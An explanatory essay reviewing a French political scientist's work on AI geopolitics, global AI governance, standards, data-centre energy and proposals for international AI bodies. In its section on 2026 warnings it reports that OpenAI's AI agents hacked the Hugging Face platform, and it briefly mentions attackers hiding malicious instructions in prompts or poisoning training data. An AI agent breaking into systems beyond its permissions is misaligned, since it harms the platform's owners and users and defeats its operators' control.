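# Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde on the Geopolitics of AI and International AI Governance

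## Who is Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, and why does she think AI needs worldwide rules?

Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde is a French political scientist who studies how states use artificial intelligence and how they try to agree on rules for it. Since February 2024 she has directed the Center for Geopolitics of Technology at the French Institute of International Relations (Ifri), an independent research institute in Paris. Her two main works on the subject are a book on AI in war, *La Guerre à l'ère de l'intelligence artificielle* (October 2024), and a study of about sixty pages on worldwide rules for AI. Ifri published the study on 3 February 2025, a week before governments and technology companies met in Paris for the AI Action Summit.

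She came to AI governance through work on weapons. She studied public policy at Sciences Po in Paris, spent a year in the War Studies department of King's College London, and earned a doctorate in political science. She joined Ifri's security centre in March 2020, according to her staff profile, *Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde*, though the author's note in her 2025 study gives 2019. There she worked on military AI, arms control and contests between states over norms. She still teaches the ethics of war and arms control at two Paris universities. In her most recent article, *L’Intelligence artificielle change-t-elle la nature de la guerre ?* (2026), she warns that humans may soon lose command of whole areas of military operations.

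The centre she runs began as a research programme in autumn 2020. Its staff study how technology shifts power between states, which infrastructure a country needs to control, who sets the rules, and how new tools affect work, health and the climate. They also study space. Ifri's *Center for Geopolitics of Technology* describes their approach as "resolutely European". Ifri relies largely on private donations, and in 2026 it had more than 90 companies and organisations as partners. This funding is relevant when its researchers write about corporate motives, though they have been critical of the technology companies.

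### The case for worldwide rules

Since 2019, governments, international organisations and companies have produced many principles, codes and laws for AI, few of them binding. In *Promesses artificielles ou régulation réelle ?*, de Roucy-Rochegonde (2025) asks why these efforts have led to so little agreement. She argues that AI needs rules at world level, describes how the existing efforts are fragmenting, and proposes ways to bring them together. Ifri's *Artificial Promises or Real Regulation?* (2025) is an English summary.

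Three terms are central to her argument. *Global governance*, in a definition she takes from the political scientist Stewart Patrick, is the collective effort of states, international organisations and other actors to address problems and seize opportunities that cross borders. It does not imply a world government. *Forum shopping* happens when diplomats discuss the same rules in many places at once. No state has the resources to be active everywhere, so each picks the venue whose rules suit its interests and constrain its competitors. *Balkanisation* is her word for the result she fears, a patchwork of competing and sometimes contradictory rules, with the United States, China and Europe each promoting their own. According to figures she gives, seven countries take part in all the main international initiatives on AI and 119 take part in none.

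She begins her argument for worldwide action with the risks of AI. Recruitment software has systematically favoured men. The American company Clearview AI took billions of photographs from social networks without permission. On jobs, she cites a McKinsey forecast that machines could take over up to 45% of working hours by 2035, and a Goldman Sachs estimate that 300 million full-time jobs are under threat. The *New York Times* sued OpenAI and Microsoft in December 2023 for training their models on its articles. On the environment, she says that training one large language model can emit as much carbon dioxide as five cars over their whole lives. That figure dates from 2019, three years before ChatGPT, so it is a poor guide to the emissions of today's models, which could be higher or lower.

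She also sees dangers to peace. Chinese, Iranian, North Korean and Russian hacking groups already use language models to write code and more convincing phishing messages. The models also create new vulnerabilities, since attackers can hide malicious instructions in a prompt or corrupt the training data. Pro-Iranian hackers broke into television news in the United Arab Emirates to broadcast a fake, AI-generated report on the war in Gaza. She also lists weapons that select and kill targets without human supervision, and the possibility that terrorists or criminals could use AI to devise new chemical or biological agents.

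She also thinks the burdens of AI are divided unfairly, both between big companies and public institutions and between North and South. A handful of companies own the chips, data and computing power, and hire away the talent, which leaves universities and public bodies with little influence. She quotes Benoît Cœuré, the head of the French competition authority, as saying that AI is the first technology that big players have dominated from the outset. Poorer countries in the South supply minerals and the "click workers" who label and filter training data, while companies build the models mainly for people in rich countries. Her example is OpenAI's use of Kenyan workers, paid less than two dollars an hour, to make ChatGPT less toxic.

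Finally, she looks at how AI affects problems that governments were already handling, such as welfare, trade, cultural diversity and nuclear stability. One of her examples is the Dutch child-benefit scandal, in which the authorities relied on an algorithm and wrongly ordered tens of thousands of families to repay their allowances. The demands drove families into poverty, and the government eventually resigned. (She writes that the "gouverneur" resigned, presumably a slip.) In Australia, the Robodebt system issued 400,000 false welfare debts, which the government had to cancel.

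The Dutch case is a vivid but odd choice. It was a domestic failure, Dutch ministers resigned over it, and nobody needed a treaty to prevent it. Her supporting estimate that 85% of AI projects will produce errors doesn't strengthen the case, because it is a forecast the consultancy Gartner made in 2018, not a measurement. Her main argument for making the rules worldwide comes later in the study and is simpler. AI companies operate in many countries, so strict rules in one country may just push them towards another with lax rules, and only common rules remove the incentive to move. This argument works well for copyright, cyberattacks and biological weapons, but hardly at all for a welfare office.

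### Extinction warnings as a diversion

De Roucy-Rochegonde's most contestable claim is that technology giants press regulators to focus on distant and sometimes far-fetched threats, including human extinction, to draw attention away from nearer issues such as intellectual property and taxation. She describes this as part of a competition between narratives of AI risk. In her view, the companies benefit because regulators occupied with the far future leave their current business alone, and because fears serious enough to justify a halt would hold back their competitors.

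She owes the first half of this to Émile Torres, a philosopher and historian of ideas about human extinction. Torres calls apocalyptic predictions a lure and says the end of humanity is a far more captivating topic than Kenyan moderators paid $1.32 an hour. The rest comes largely from Benjamin Pajot, an associate fellow at her centre. In *Les risques de l'IA*, Pajot (2024) examined the stories that companies and campaigners tell about AI and asked what each teller stood to gain. He noted that licences, compulsory declarations and limits on open models all raise the cost of entering the market. He also found that organisations funded by technology billionaires were lobbying in Washington on extinction risk and had paid for a network of congressional staff. Like Torres, he uses the label "tescrealism" for a group of Silicon Valley creeds, including transhumanism and effective altruism, which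 he says share the expectation that machines will match human intelligence.

De Roucy-Rochegonde's own evidence is mostly about inconsistency between what AI leaders and companies say and what they do. Elon Musk and Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, warn of catastrophe and call for strict rules, yet they race to build the technology and work to weaken proposed rules. Meta, Google, Microsoft and Amazon have cut their ethics teams. In May 2024 OpenAI dissolved the team responsible for the safety of a future superintelligence. This suggests that the company's concern was shallow, but it is an odd fit for her argument because the company was neglecting the same distant danger that, by her account, it was playing up.

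She writes that such figures feigned fear of catastrophe in an open letter of May 2023 calling for a moratorium on generative AI, so as to slow their competitors and catch up. There was no such letter. The Future of Life Institute, an American non-profit, published its call for a pause in March 2023, and Musk signed it but Altman did not. The May text was a one-sentence statement from the Center for AI Safety that placed the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Altman signed it, but it did not call for a moratorium. Pajot had correctly tied the moratorium to the Future of Life Institute, adding that Musk financed the institute while running companies that competed with the leaders.

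The wrong month matters more than such an error usually would because she conflates the two documents and so attributes a desire to catch up to the whole industry. That motive is plausible for Musk, who was behind, but makes no sense for Altman, who was ahead and asked nobody to stop.

The diversion, if it was one, may also not have worked well. By her account, European legislators responded to ChatGPT in 2023 by adding duties for general-purpose models that might pose systemic risks, and they kept the rules on software that sorts job applications. Not every warning came from someone with a product to protect, either. She opens her study with Geoffrey Hinton, the Nobel laureate who left Google in May 2023 and spoke publicly of a risk to humanity. In June 2026 her centre hosted a debate, announced in Ifri's *AI and Systemic Risks*, between Hinton and Arthur Mensch, the head of the French company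 Mistral.

### The warnings of 2026

The argument intensified again in the summer of 2026. In July, OpenAI's AI agents hacked Hugging Face, a platform on which developers share models. In September a researcher publicly resigned from Anthropic, and within days AI companies were calling for a slowdown, as Una Hajdari reported in Euronews' *Les géants de l'IA appellent à freiner par crainte d'une dérive* (2026). Pajot signed the centre's response, *L'IA hors de sa boîte* (2026), so it should not count as the view of the centre's director. He blames the July incident above all on OpenAI's inadequate security settings and accuses the company of shifting the responsibility elsewhere. He is suspicious of the AI giants' sudden, unanimous call for a pause and regulation, because he sees a danger of regulatory capture, in which rules end up serving the companies they should restrain.

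David Sacks, an adviser to President Trump, used the same phrase about proposals from Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, according to Axios in *AI leaders beg* (December 2026). Pajot thinks good regulation is necessary and Sacks is hostile to most of it, so the suspicion evidently does not depend on one's politics. But it has changed since 2023. When all the leaders ask for restraint together, they can't each be trying to slow the others down, but they may still want to keep out everyone behind them.

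Amodei's proposals are a reasonable test of that. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (November 2026), he opposed a general pause but asked for mandatory risk assessments, outside testing, evaluators inside the laboratories and a government power to block risky training. He also suggested a wait of perhaps 60 to 90 days before a much stronger model could help build its successor. All of these rules would bind Anthropic, and the wait would most affect whichever company was ahead. A large company may still find the rules easier to comply with than a small one would. But Mensch made the same complaint about the European Union's AI Act, saying that it favoured incumbents with armies of lawyers, and de Roucy-Rochegonde reports his complaint while still supporting the Act. If an advantage for big companies doesn't discredit the European law, it can't by itself discredit Amodei's plan.

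The other evidence comes from people who do not set company strategy. In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed an open letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, asking the US government to back an international effort on tools to "deliberately pace" automated AI development. In November, Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* that many staff no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. A company loses sales by withholding its best product, so doing this for publicity would be expensive. The researcher who left Anthropic had also worked at OpenAI, and he accused both companies of irresponsibility. Lovely (2026) recounts in *Arrêter l'IA ?* that he insisted the people building AI sincerely think it could kill everyone by the end of the decade, and that this was not a marketing stunt.

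Many insiders seem to fear extinction sincerely, and the claim that extinction talk is only a tactic has become hard to defend, though some executives quite likely profit from it too. Neither point settles whether the fear is justified, because sincere people can be wrong and a company can gain from a correct warning, as a maker of smoke alarms does. Asking who the remedy would burden shows whether a warning serves its speaker, but judging whether it is true requires examining the AI systems themselves. De Roucy-Rochegonde calls some of the threats far-fetched but gives no technical reason for thinking so.

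Pajot did give one in 2024, when he pointed out that the models still failed at some fairly elementary problems. That point is much less convincing now that, as Lovely describes, Anthropic's Mythos model has rapidly found serious flaws in some of the most secure systems in the world. This doesn't show that extinction is likely, but it does mean that the loss of control over AI has to be taken seriously. Some French sceptics have become less certain. In *Une pause IA entre quoi et quoi ?*, Noyon (2026) presents the charge of diversion sympathetically, then admits that he has doubts about it. He compares the dispute with the climate debates of a decade ago, when critics accused those who predicted collapse of drowning out the question of who would suffer and when. More sober approaches won the argument, but talk of catastrophe survives in the form of tipping points, and he finds it hard to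 dismiss altogether.

De Roucy-Rochegonde's case for worldwide rules doesn't depend on her charge that warnings about extinction are a diversion. Copyright, click work and cyberattacks are problems whether or not anyone is exaggerating the risk of extinction. If the warnings turn out to be right, the danger would be a better reason for common rules than most of the ones on her list, because no country could keep it outside its borders.

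## What does she say about the US-China rivalry and Europe's place in it?

De Roucy-Rochegonde describes the race for AI as a contest between the United States, China and Europe. She acknowledges that American and Chinese companies dominate the technology. Europe is a contender mainly because it is good at writing rules. She thinks rules matter in this race as much as money, data, algorithms, computing power and talent, which is why each of the three promotes its own rules.

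### Three ways of writing rules

The European Union chose to regulate AI mainly through a single law, the AI Act, which has been in force since 1 August 2024 and sorts uses of AI by risk. It bans a few uses, such as scoring citizens' social behaviour. For "high-risk" uses, such as software that filters job applications, companies have to meet requirements on data, transparency, security and human oversight, and assess the system before they sell it and while it is in use. For chatbots and deepfakes, they only have to make sure people know they are dealing with AI. Developers of general-purpose models have the separate duties that legislators added in 2023. The Act doesn't regulate most other uses, and it exempts all military ones because national governments are responsible for defence.

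China started earlier and regulated one application at a time. Its rules covered recommendation algorithms in 2021 and synthetic content in 2022. Providers have to label AI-generated content and make sure it doesn't harm "the image of the nation". The two sets of rules also created a registry where companies file details of their algorithms with the authorities, which she calls the cornerstone of the Chinese system. Rules on generative AI followed in July 2023 and cover foreign companies that serve the Chinese public. Following Matt Sheehan, an American specialist on Chinese AI policy, she says that mid-level officials, academics, journalists and company researchers work out the rules by debating them, and she rejects the common idea that Xi Jinping dictates them from above. The main motive, though, is the Communist Party's fear of political unrest.

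China launched its own Global AI Governance Initiative in October 2023, and it helps countries in the South build their AI capacity, partly through the BRICS+ group of emerging economies. De Roucy-Rochegonde expected China to increase this help, including technology transfers, as the United States withdrew from multilateral bodies under Trump. She expected China to spread its technical standards and win markets in return. She notes that China filed more than 60% of the world's generative AI patents between 2014 and 2023, but that few of them have become references elsewhere.

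The United States relied mostly on persuasion. The Biden administration published a non-binding "Blueprint for an AI Bill of Rights" in 2022, along with a voluntary risk-management framework and a set of voluntary promises from the leading developers. Its executive order of October 2023 went further and required federal agencies to set up tests for high-risk systems. But presidents can revoke executive orders, and Trump revoked this one on 20 January 2025, within hours of taking office. De Roucy-Rochegonde thought some of its principles might survive inside the agencies, but she feared the influence of technology magnates on the new administration. Her pessimism about federal rules looks justified so far. Trump has since told foreign leaders that "we oppose any form of robust regulation", according to Bloomberg's *Trump warns against robust regulations...* (November 2026), although he also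 said that AI's "bad elements" need careful management.

The day after he revoked the order, Trump announced Stargate, a plan by OpenAI, Oracle and the Japanese investor SoftBank to spend $500 billion over four years on AI infrastructure in the United States. De Roucy-Rochegonde told the French broadcaster RFI that she saw the name as Trump's deliberate reference to "Star Wars", Ronald Reagan's missile-defence programme of the 1980s. She also likened the AI race to the race to the Moon, which she called a race for prestige. David Coffey's report *AI showcase pays off for France, but US tech scepticism endures* includes the interview.

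She is almost certainly wrong about the name Stargate. De Roucy-Rochegonde and Buffard (2025) mention in a footnote to *AI, Data Centers and Energy Demand* that Sam Altman was already talking about a data centre called Stargate in March 2024, when Biden was president. The space race is a better comparison, but an imperfect one. Governments paid for the Moon landings and everyone could see who had won, whereas private investors are paying for most of Stargate and expect to sell what it produces.

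### How a rule becomes power

The most useful part of her account concerns technical standards. The AI Act requires high-risk systems to be "robust", but an engineer can't apply that word until someone decides what to measure and what result is good enough. The European Commission left that decision to CEN and CENELEC, two European standards bodies which, she explains, adopt standards from the worldwide bodies ISO and IEC. A company that follows the finished European standard can presume that it complies with the corresponding part of the law. Whoever drafts the standard therefore decides much of what the law means in practice.

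The people who draft AI standards often work for the companies concerned. Countries choose their delegates to ISO's committee on AI by nationality, regardless of employer, and de Roucy-Rochegonde reports that the most active delegates work for Microsoft, IBM, Google and Huawei. In 2022 the heads of the Irish and Austrian delegations worked for Huawei, and the heads of the British and German delegations worked for Microsoft. Huawei's job description for one such expert included the aim "contrer la législation européenne" (to counter European legislation). At ETSI, the European body for telecommunications standards, members pay for their seats and get more votes if they pay a higher fee, so few European companies take part. She also sees a deliberate policy of the Chinese state behind the Chinese companies' participation, a view she takes from the researcher Paul Timmers.

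Her evidence for this is thinner than its detail suggests, because most of it comes from one interview with an unnamed standards expert. A delegate who works for a technology company also doesn't necessarily vote for its interests. Most people who understand AI well enough to write a standard work for such companies, and the head of a national delegation is supposed to present a position that a national committee has agreed. ETSI's pay-for-votes system also matters less here, since the Commission didn't give ETSI the AI Act work. But companies can still shape a standard without conspiring. If only people from four companies have the time and money to attend, the standard will probably suit those companies.

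The standards for the AI Act are also late. Under the original timetable, the bans applied from February 2025, the duties for general-purpose models from August 2025, most of the rest from August 2026 and the last part from August 2027. In November 2025 the Commission proposed, in its Digital Omnibus, delaying the high-risk rules until the standards were ready. The proposed final deadlines were December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and August 2028 for AI inside products that other safety laws already cover. This supports de Roucy-Rochegonde's view that the real rules are made in the standards, but it fits less well with her picture of Europe as the bloc that leads by legislating first.

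### Will other countries copy the AI Act?

She hopes that the AI Act will produce a new "Brussels effect". The legal scholar Anu Bradford coined this term for the spread of European rules abroad, which happens when foreign companies find it simplest to follow them everywhere or when foreign governments copy them. De Roucy-Rochegonde points to the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, which inspired similar laws in Brazil, China, South Korea and Chile. (She dates its enactment to 2019, but it had applied since May 2018.) The AI Act also binds foreign companies that sell in the Union, and the size of the European market gives them a reason to comply. She adds that much depends on how the United States and China respond.

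So far the effect looks weaker than it did for data protection. South Korea's AI law, in force since January 2026, puts stricter duties on "high-impact" uses, much as the European law does, but its fines are far smaller. Japan passed a law in 2025 to promote AI, with no penalties. Britain still has no dedicated AI law, and its prime minister wants international principles to come first, as Business Quarter reported in *Britain prioritises international agreement on AI regulation* (December 2026). Governments considering whether to copy the AI Act will also have noticed that the Commission wants to postpone its most demanding part.

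Companies can also avoid European rules by keeping a product off the European market. Meta did this with its AI assistant in 2024, and told Brussels to stop "rejecting progress". It launched the assistant in Europe in March 2025, so the market was evidently too big to give up for long. It is less clear whether that will stay true. In *Comment la technologie redessine l'ordre mondial*, an article in Ifri's journal, Bradford (2026) writes that AI is giving large companies unprecedented power over states.

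### Does regulation slow innovation?

About thirty companies complained in an open letter in September 2024 that inconsistent regulation was making Europe less innovative than other regions. De Roucy-Rochegonde says nobody has shown this, or that regulation weakens the West against its rivals. She thinks the big American companies use the fear of China to argue for as few rules as possible. In her view, European rules help innovation because they give companies legal certainty, replace 27 sets of national rules with one, and open the market to smaller firms.

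Her account of France fits awkwardly with this. During the negotiations on the AI Act, she writes, Paris claimed to be defending innovation but really wanted to protect the growth of Mistral, which she called a "French nugget" in the RFI interview. She is probably right about French motives. But if strict rules would have held back Mistral, the most innovative AI company in Europe, then protecting its growth and defending innovation were mostly the same goal. The French government at least believed that the rules had a downside.

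"Not demonstrated" is also too strong as a general claim, because there was already evidence when she wrote that the GDPR, her own model of a successful European law, had reduced innovation. Janssen, Kesler and colleagues (2022), in *GDPR and the Lost Generation of Innovative Apps*, studied apps in Google's Play Store and found that the law led about a third of them to leave, while the number of new apps fell by half. The gain in privacy may well justify that loss. It is too early to say how the AI Act will affect innovation, because too little of it has applied for long enough.

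Her claim about geopolitical weakness holds up better. China adopted detailed, binding rules on AI before Europe did, and Chinese companies still became the main challengers to the American ones. Military AI is another test, though she doesn't use it this way. The AI Act doesn't apply to weapons, so if it were Europe's main handicap, European companies should be doing much better in defence than in civilian AI, and by her own account they are not.

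### Defence technology without the AI Act

Papaemmanuel and de Roucy-Rochegonde (2026), in *Europe at the Deftech Crossroads*, describe how software companies are taking over part of the arms business. Traditional manufacturers wait for a government to order a weapon, then spend years developing it. Newer companies such as Anduril and Palantir build a product with their own or investors' money, improve it quickly and count on the government to buy it. The war in Ukraine has shown why this appeals to armies. Ukraine bought as many as 4.5 million small first-person-view drones in 2025 for over $2.6 billion, or a little under $600 each. Its Delta system combines data from drones, satellites, radars and ground units so commanders can choose targets within minutes.

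They argue that Europe has missed several chances to keep up. A proposed merger of EADS and BAE Systems might have created a European giant, but it failed in 2012 because governments couldn't agree on who would control the company. Europe also produced no digital companies on the American scale, and it now depends entirely on foreign suppliers for the platforms, infrastructure and de facto standards of military computing. It has start-ups, including Helsing and Quantum Systems in Germany, but many can't get from a working prototype to mass production. Established companies distrust them and sometimes buy them, as Safran did with the French image-analysis company Preligens in 2024.

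Their remedy is "hybridization". Large manufacturers would contribute integration, certification and production, and start-ups would contribute speed. Armies would combine a few expensive, decisive weapons with large numbers of cheap ones. Their seven priorities include open technical architectures that let any supplier's equipment connect, public money for prototypes and production lines before there is a contract, and a shared store of military data for training and testing AI. They also want governments to concentrate on a few critical technologies and to stop failing projects quickly.

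Most of this is sensible, and the proposal for open architectures extends her argument about standards to weapons, since a supplier that controls the interface can lock everyone else out. But none of the seven priorities is a plan for European cloud computing or chips, although the article describes command of the cloud as a decisive step in America's lead. It also doesn't estimate the programme's cost. The article recommends more money for defence start-ups, and Papaemmanuel sits on the board of Defense Angels, a network that invests in them.

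In the article, de Roucy-Rochegonde wants strict rules for civilian AI and fewer bureaucratic obstacles for military AI, but the same companies and often the same models serve both. She doesn't resolve this tension, which also exists in European policy. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2026), Brussels protects fundamental rights in civilian AI while accelerating innovation in military AI, and has no good way of moving technology responsibly between the two.

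Strategic autonomy, meaning Europe's ability to act without depending on foreign technology or consent, is therefore some way off. In *European Rearmament at a Crossroads*, Fried expects Europe to keep relying on American capabilities in the short term and treats autonomy as a long-term project. Ifri's *Le virage militaire de la tech*, published in September 2026, likewise warns that Europe still depends heavily on American infrastructure as Silicon Valley turns towards military work. De Roucy-Rochegonde's Ifri profile does not list that study among her publications, so it is not evidence of her own view.

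### Electricity, chips and computing power

She and Adrien Buffard, then a master's student in energy at Sciences Po, studied the physical side of the race, namely how much electricity AI uses and whether power grids can keep up. Between 2010 and 2018, data centres' computing work rose by 550% but their electricity use rose by only 6%, thanks to better cooling and more efficient equipment. Then the gains from cooling stalled, and consumption, including that of cryptocurrencies, reached 460 terawatt-hours (TWh) in 2022.

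AI still used "less than 0.2%" of the world's electricity, according to De Roucy-Rochegonde and Buffard's headline figure. They say that data centres use 1 to 1.3% of the total and that AI accounts for about 10% of that, which gives 0.10 to 0.13%. Elsewhere in the study they put AI's part of data centre use at 10 to 15%, which raises the upper end to 0.195%, still below 0.2%.

Newer estimates from the International Energy Agency (IEA) are slightly higher. Data centres now use 1.5% of the world's electricity, according to Toulouse School of Economics' *Big Tech's insatiable thirst for energy*, and AI accounted for 15% of their demand in 2024, according to a paper that Urvoy-Keller quotes in *AI, Infrastructure, Energy*. Multiplying the two gives about 0.22%, so the headline was already a little out of date when the study came out. The study's forecast that data centres will use between 1,000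 and 2,000 TWh in 2030 may be too high, however. The IEA expects about 945 TWh, according to Dataconomy's *IEA warns AI could double global data center energy use by 2030* (2025).

The study's figure of 0.0005 watt-hours for a text request to ChatGPT can't be right. On the same page, the study estimates that putting generative AI into every Google search would use 29.2 TWh a year. At 0.0005 watt-hours each, that would be about 58 quadrillion searches a year, or some seven million for every person on Earth. The two estimates presumably come from sources that measured very different things.

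De Roucy-Rochegonde is right that the location of data centres matters more than their total electricity use worldwide. Data centres will cause only about 5% of the growth in world electricity demand by 2030, far less than air conditioning or electric cars. But they already take more than 20% of Ireland's electricity and took a quarter of Virginia's in 2023. A company can build a data centre in one or two years, while a high-voltage line takes eight to ten. France has an advantage because it has surplus nuclear power, and in February 2025 the state-owned utility EDF offered digital companies four sites with grid connections and 2 gigawatts of power.

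The study is a poor guide to the balance between the United States and China because it compares countries by their number of data centres. By that count, the United States has 51% of the world's total, Europe about 15% and China only 4%. By electricity use, the shares are 45% for the United States, 25% for China and 15% for Europe, according to IEA figures in BOND's *Trends in Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The gap in China's figures is probably due to the size of its centres. According to the study, small centres make up about half of the total but only 10% of the load, so a count understates the share of a country with a few very large ones.

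Electricity doesn't settle the matter either, because AI depends on the number and quality of the chips. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that one of China's largest AI data centres has about 7% of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. The estimate compares two sites, not two countries, but it is consistent with Epoch AI's other findings. Epoch AI reports that China has plenty of energy, but that Huawei makes far fewer chips than the American company Nvidia, and its best ones use more energy for the same work. De Roucy-Rochegonde and Buffard had noted that Chinese companies stockpiled Nvidia chips before the American export controls of 2022. They were also somewhat cautious about how cheap DeepSeek was, the Chinese model that alarmed American investors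 in January 2025. The widely cited figure of roughly $6 million covered only one phase of training, and the company's total capital spending was an estimated $1.6 billion.

To catch up, the European Commission plans to build seven AI "gigafactories", or very large computing centres, for about €30 billion, according to Xinhua's *EU leaders discuss AI competitiveness, agree on Ukraine peace talks team* (November 2026). This is well under a tenth of what Stargate's backers announced. The EU's special envoy for industrial AI wants Europe to have 15% of the world's computing capacity by 2030, EUbusiness reports in *Europe must seize opportunity of AI to drive growth, says EU's AI envoy* (November 2026). Europe already uses 15% of the world's data-centre electricity, so its centres must do less computing per unit of electricity than those elsewhere, probably because fewer of them contain AI chips.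 Buying those chips will not make Europe autonomous. De Roucy-Rochegonde and Buffard say that Nvidia has 88% of sales of graphics processors, the main chips for AI, and that one Taiwanese company makes over 90% of all AI chips. For now, Europe would control a gigafactory's building and power supply, but the United States could still restrict the chips.

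## What international body does she want, and what came of the Paris summit?

Besides the rules that the United States, China and Europe have written for themselves, de Roucy-Rochegonde maps these international efforts to govern AI:

| Effort | Date | Who takes part | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Principles of the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries | 2019, updated 2024 | 47 countries | Non-binding principles and a widely used definition of AI |
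| Global Partnership on AI | 2019 | 28 states and the EU | Expert working groups |
| Recommendation of UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture | November 2021 | 193 member states | Non-binding ethical standard |
| G7 "Hiroshima Process" | May 2023 | The G7 countries and the European Commission | Voluntary eleven-point code for companies |
| AI summits | From November 2023 | 28 signatories at Bletchley Park, including the United States and China | Declarations and company pledges |
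| UN General Assembly resolution | March 2024 | 193 member states | Non-binding call for rules and wider access |
| Council of Europe convention | May 2024 | 11 signatories by early 2025 | Treaty, binding on those who ratify it |

She counts seven countries that belong to every main initiative and 119 that belong to none. That count can't cover everything in the table and must leave out the UN's own work, since all of UNESCO's members adopted its recommendation. Most countries can therefore discuss AI at the UN, but they don't belong to the smaller groups in which countries with large AI industries make commitments to each other. Canada and France founded the Global Partnership partly to link North and South, but it has only seven members from the South.

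She has little faith in companies' promises. Google, Facebook, IBM, Microsoft and Amazon founded a partnership on AI ethics in 2016, eight technology companies promised in 2024 to follow the UNESCO recommendation, and sixteen made safety pledges at a summit in Seoul the same year. She sees much corporate ethics as "ethics washing", a show of concern that protects a company's reputation. She says ethical commitments suit companies because they are subjective and nobody checks them.

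She calls the Council of Europe convention promising because it is binding and because both the United States and the EU signed it. The Council of Europe is a human-rights organisation separate from the EU. But the United States signed under Biden, and a signature commits a state to little until it ratifies. The convention also exempts national security and lets each country choose whether to apply the rules directly to private companies or deal with them in some other way. Companies build nearly all the most capable AI, so that choice leaves a large gap in a text she presents as a model for the world.

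### The United Nations and "summit diplomacy"

She thinks the UN is the best place to write common rules because its universal membership leaves less room for forum shopping. This is a good argument for the legitimacy of UN rules, but it doesn't explain why a powerful state would stop forum shopping, since a state can belong to the UN and still make its most important agreements elsewhere.

She admits that the UN has achieved little so far. The Security Council held its first meeting on AI in July 2023. Secretary-General António Guterres then appointed 39 experts, who concluded that a technology that crosses borders needs a global approach, but their advice binds nobody. The General Assembly's resolution of March 2024 doesn't either. (She writes that 193 countries voted for it. The Assembly in fact adopted it without a vote, which asks even less of a government.)

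She uses "summit diplomacy" to mean governments hosting big conferences to present themselves as leaders on AI. Rishi Sunak, then Britain's prime minister, wanted the Bletchley summit to be his political legacy, and France wanted to show that Paris was a world capital of AI. She quotes the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who complained in 2024 that people had come to see AI as a vehicle for economic nationalism.

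She does count the Bletchley summit as a diplomatic success, and she is hopeful about the AI safety institutes, which Sunak launched just before it. These are government bodies that test AI models, and ten of them met in San Francisco in November 2024. She thinks they could become a source of international standards that start from concrete technical problems. If they do, a small group of countries, rather than the UN, will have produced one of the most practical results of these years.

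She thinks agreement is difficult anywhere because governments protect their own companies and fear falling behind. Poorer countries are torn because rules could protect them from harms they are often the first to suffer, but could also keep them from developing through technology. She therefore wants richer countries to offer them access to AI along with the rules. She also wants a place for campaign groups, which she thinks may be the best counterweight to the technology companies. She cites as a precedent the pressure from campaigners that led to bans on anti-personnel mines and cluster munitions.

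### CERN, the IAEA and the IPCC

Most proposals for a new AI body borrow from an existing one. LAION, a German non-profit, wants an AI equivalent of CERN, the public, international and open particle physics laboratory near Geneva. The new laboratory would have some 100,000 accelerators (chips such as graphics processors). Participating states would run it, researchers from many countries could use it with the right clearance, and all results would be public. De Roucy-Rochegonde likes the idea of freeing research from the big companies. But the laboratory would have no way to monitor or verify what anyone else was doing, so it could not regulate AI.

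It would also struggle to keep up with companies like Elon Musk's xAI, which had about 100,000 such chips in a single data centre in 2024. Publishing every result is hard to reconcile with her fear that terrorists or criminals could use AI to devise weapons, since requiring clearance for users doesn't help much if anybody can read what they find.

The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) has 178 member states, promotes peaceful nuclear technology and carries out inspections to detect violations of the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Sunak, Guterres and Sam Altman of OpenAI have all favoured a similar body for AI. De Roucy-Rochegonde sees the appeal, because AI also has both peaceful and military uses. Governments now discuss AI's peaceful and military uses separately, which she thinks makes little sense.

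Her objection is that governments should settle the rules before they create an agency. States founded the IAEA in 1957, but it could not effectively control weapons programmes until the Non-Proliferation Treaty came into force in 1970. She says politicians in a hurry to create institutions forget that the power to inspect comes from binding commitments by states, which need to be backed by sanctions. She draws on the historian Elisabeth Roehrlich, who credits the success of the inspections to legal agreements between the agency and its members and to technical tools for checking compliance.

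The history supports only half of this. The IAEA did need the treaty to do its job properly. But by 1970 it was thirteen years old and had already inspected some reactors under separate agreements, so the negotiators could give the work to experienced inspectors. If governments had waited for the treaty before founding an agency, inspections would probably have started later. An AI agency with modest powers could likewise use the time before a treaty to learn how to check what a company is training and what the model can do.

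The Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change (IPCC) summarises climate research for governments. Sunak and Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, both cited it as an inspiration. (De Roucy-Rochegonde says it also organises the annual COP climate summits, but those are held under the UN climate convention.) The plans for an "IPCC of AI" excluded policy recommendations from the start. The panel would review research, identify common concerns and set out options. She thinks this would be useful, especially as companies reveal so little about their models, but she doesn't expect it to lead to a binding treaty.

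The climate precedent is a little more encouraging, because the IPCC helped to bring about treaties. It published its first report in 1990, and governments agreed the UN climate convention in 1992 and binding emission targets for rich countries in 1997. World emissions still kept rising, so she is right that a panel doesn't constrain anyone.

She also thinks nuclear technology is a poor comparison for AI in general. Governments control most nuclear technology, while a few companies hold the most capable AI and are selling it. AI is also much cheaper and easier to make than enriched uranium, so it can spread to criminals and other groups that no government controls.

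This is true of most AI but less true of the most advanced models. Training one takes a huge number of chips, and nearly all of those come from one Taiwanese company, so inspectors could count them. The comparison fails once training ends, because a finished model is very easy to copy. Inspectors would need to find a dangerous model before its developer released it or somebody stole it.

In October 2026, Pascal Lamy, a former head of the World Trade Organization, used the nuclear comparison differently, as a warning about AI's risks. He also called for international agreements, according to LCP's *L’intelligence artificielle, c’est un peu comme la bombe nucléaire* (2026). De Roucy-Rochegonde could agree with both points without accepting the IAEA as a model.

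### A conductor for the existing efforts

She proposes an international body that would harmonise the existing initiatives and divide the work among them, for example by giving one the ethical questions and another the security or commercial ones. She calls it a "chef d'orchestre" (conductor) and says it should build on what exists. The UN and the OECD took a small step in this direction in September 2024, when they agreed to combine the UN's universal reach with the OECD's technical expertise.

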